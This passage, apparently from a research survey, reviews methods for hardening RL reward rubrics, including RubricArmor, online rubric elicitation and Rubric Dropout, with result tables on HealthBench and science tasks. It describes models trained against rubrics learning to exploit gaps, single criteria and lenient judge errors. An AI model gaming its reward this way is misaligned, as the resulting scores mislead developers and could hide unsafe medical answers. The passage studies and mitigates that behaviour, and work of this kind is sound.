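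RubricArmor closes gaps and tightens vague criteria without expert labour or reference answers, but a language model has to recognise each defect before the rubric can change. The model will catch an obvious error, such as placing Paris in Asia, but GPT-4.1 often missed wrong doses in Farrow and colleagues' tests. An attacker that inserted a wrong dose might therefore fail to convince the second judge that anything was wrong, and the rubric would keep the kind of gap a doctor would most want closed.

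### Adding or dropping criteria during training

People writing a rubric before training can't anticipate every habit the model will develop. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. This can fill a gap in the rubric soon after the model starts exploiting it. However, a comparison can produce a useful criterion only if whoever makes it notices the fault without the rubric's help. Yang and colleagues also object that methods of this kind learn from whatever answers are available and don't search for answers that exploit the rubric.

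*Rubric Dropout* ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, and scores all answers to the same question on the ones that remain, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward only some of the time.

Dropout makes the reward for one-criterion tricks noisier without making it smaller on average. Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 8 points, one through a single criterion worth 8 and the other through eight criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 4 points. But the first lead is either 8 or 0, with a standard deviation of 4, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

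They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them on other questions. The medical test was the hard part of HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics. They measured success with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the 8B model's best score and its average late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

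| | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% dropout | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In medicine, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a higher score than continuing with dropout. But a developer has to pay for regular checks by the stronger judge to find that point, whereas dropout costs nothing extra.

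Dropout also reduced judge errors that favoured the model. Late in training, the overclaim fraction (the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected) was 40.4% in medicine without dropout and 37.2% with 50% dropout. In science it fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Ignoring 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7. The opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ, scored 27.0, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

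Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, both are ignored only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the whole requirement is ignored about half the time. This reportedly improved scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of subject and model size.

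Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run per setting. Only the 4B medical model has repeat runs. Its two runs with ordinary 50% dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout, so the gain in the first run disappeared in the second. The reported 2.8-point advantage of Block Dropout over ordinary dropout on this model comes from comparing the later run of each, while in the earlier runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher. The science gains for the 8B model are larger than this variation between runs, but the medical gains are not.

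### Would these repairs work on experts' rubrics?

Experiments on several of these methods used physicians' rubrics for testing but trained the models on rubrics written by other models.

| Repair | Mainly addresses | Expert-written rubrics used for | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric | Compensation, some gaps | Testing | DeepSeek-V4-Pro applying physicians' criteria |
| Rubricon | Gaps | Testing | Three models applying physicians' rubrics |
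| RubricArmor | Gaps, vague criteria | Nothing | Known preferences, then GPT-4.1 |
| Rubric Dropout | Exploited judge errors | Testing | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with physicians' rubrics in medicine |
| Catalogue of faults | Both | Inserting faults | Recognition of the inserted fault |

Experts' rubrics differ from RubricHub's in ways that affect how well these changes would work. HealthBench's median rubric has 11 criteria, so 50% dropout would leave five or six, and a rare but vital warning would go unrewarded half the time. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per task. Dropout always keeps at least three, so it would have no effect, and grouping two criteria would turn the rubric into a single pass-or-fail test. Searching for missing criteria could help most with rubrics this short, especially if the physician who wrote the original decided which new criteria to keep.
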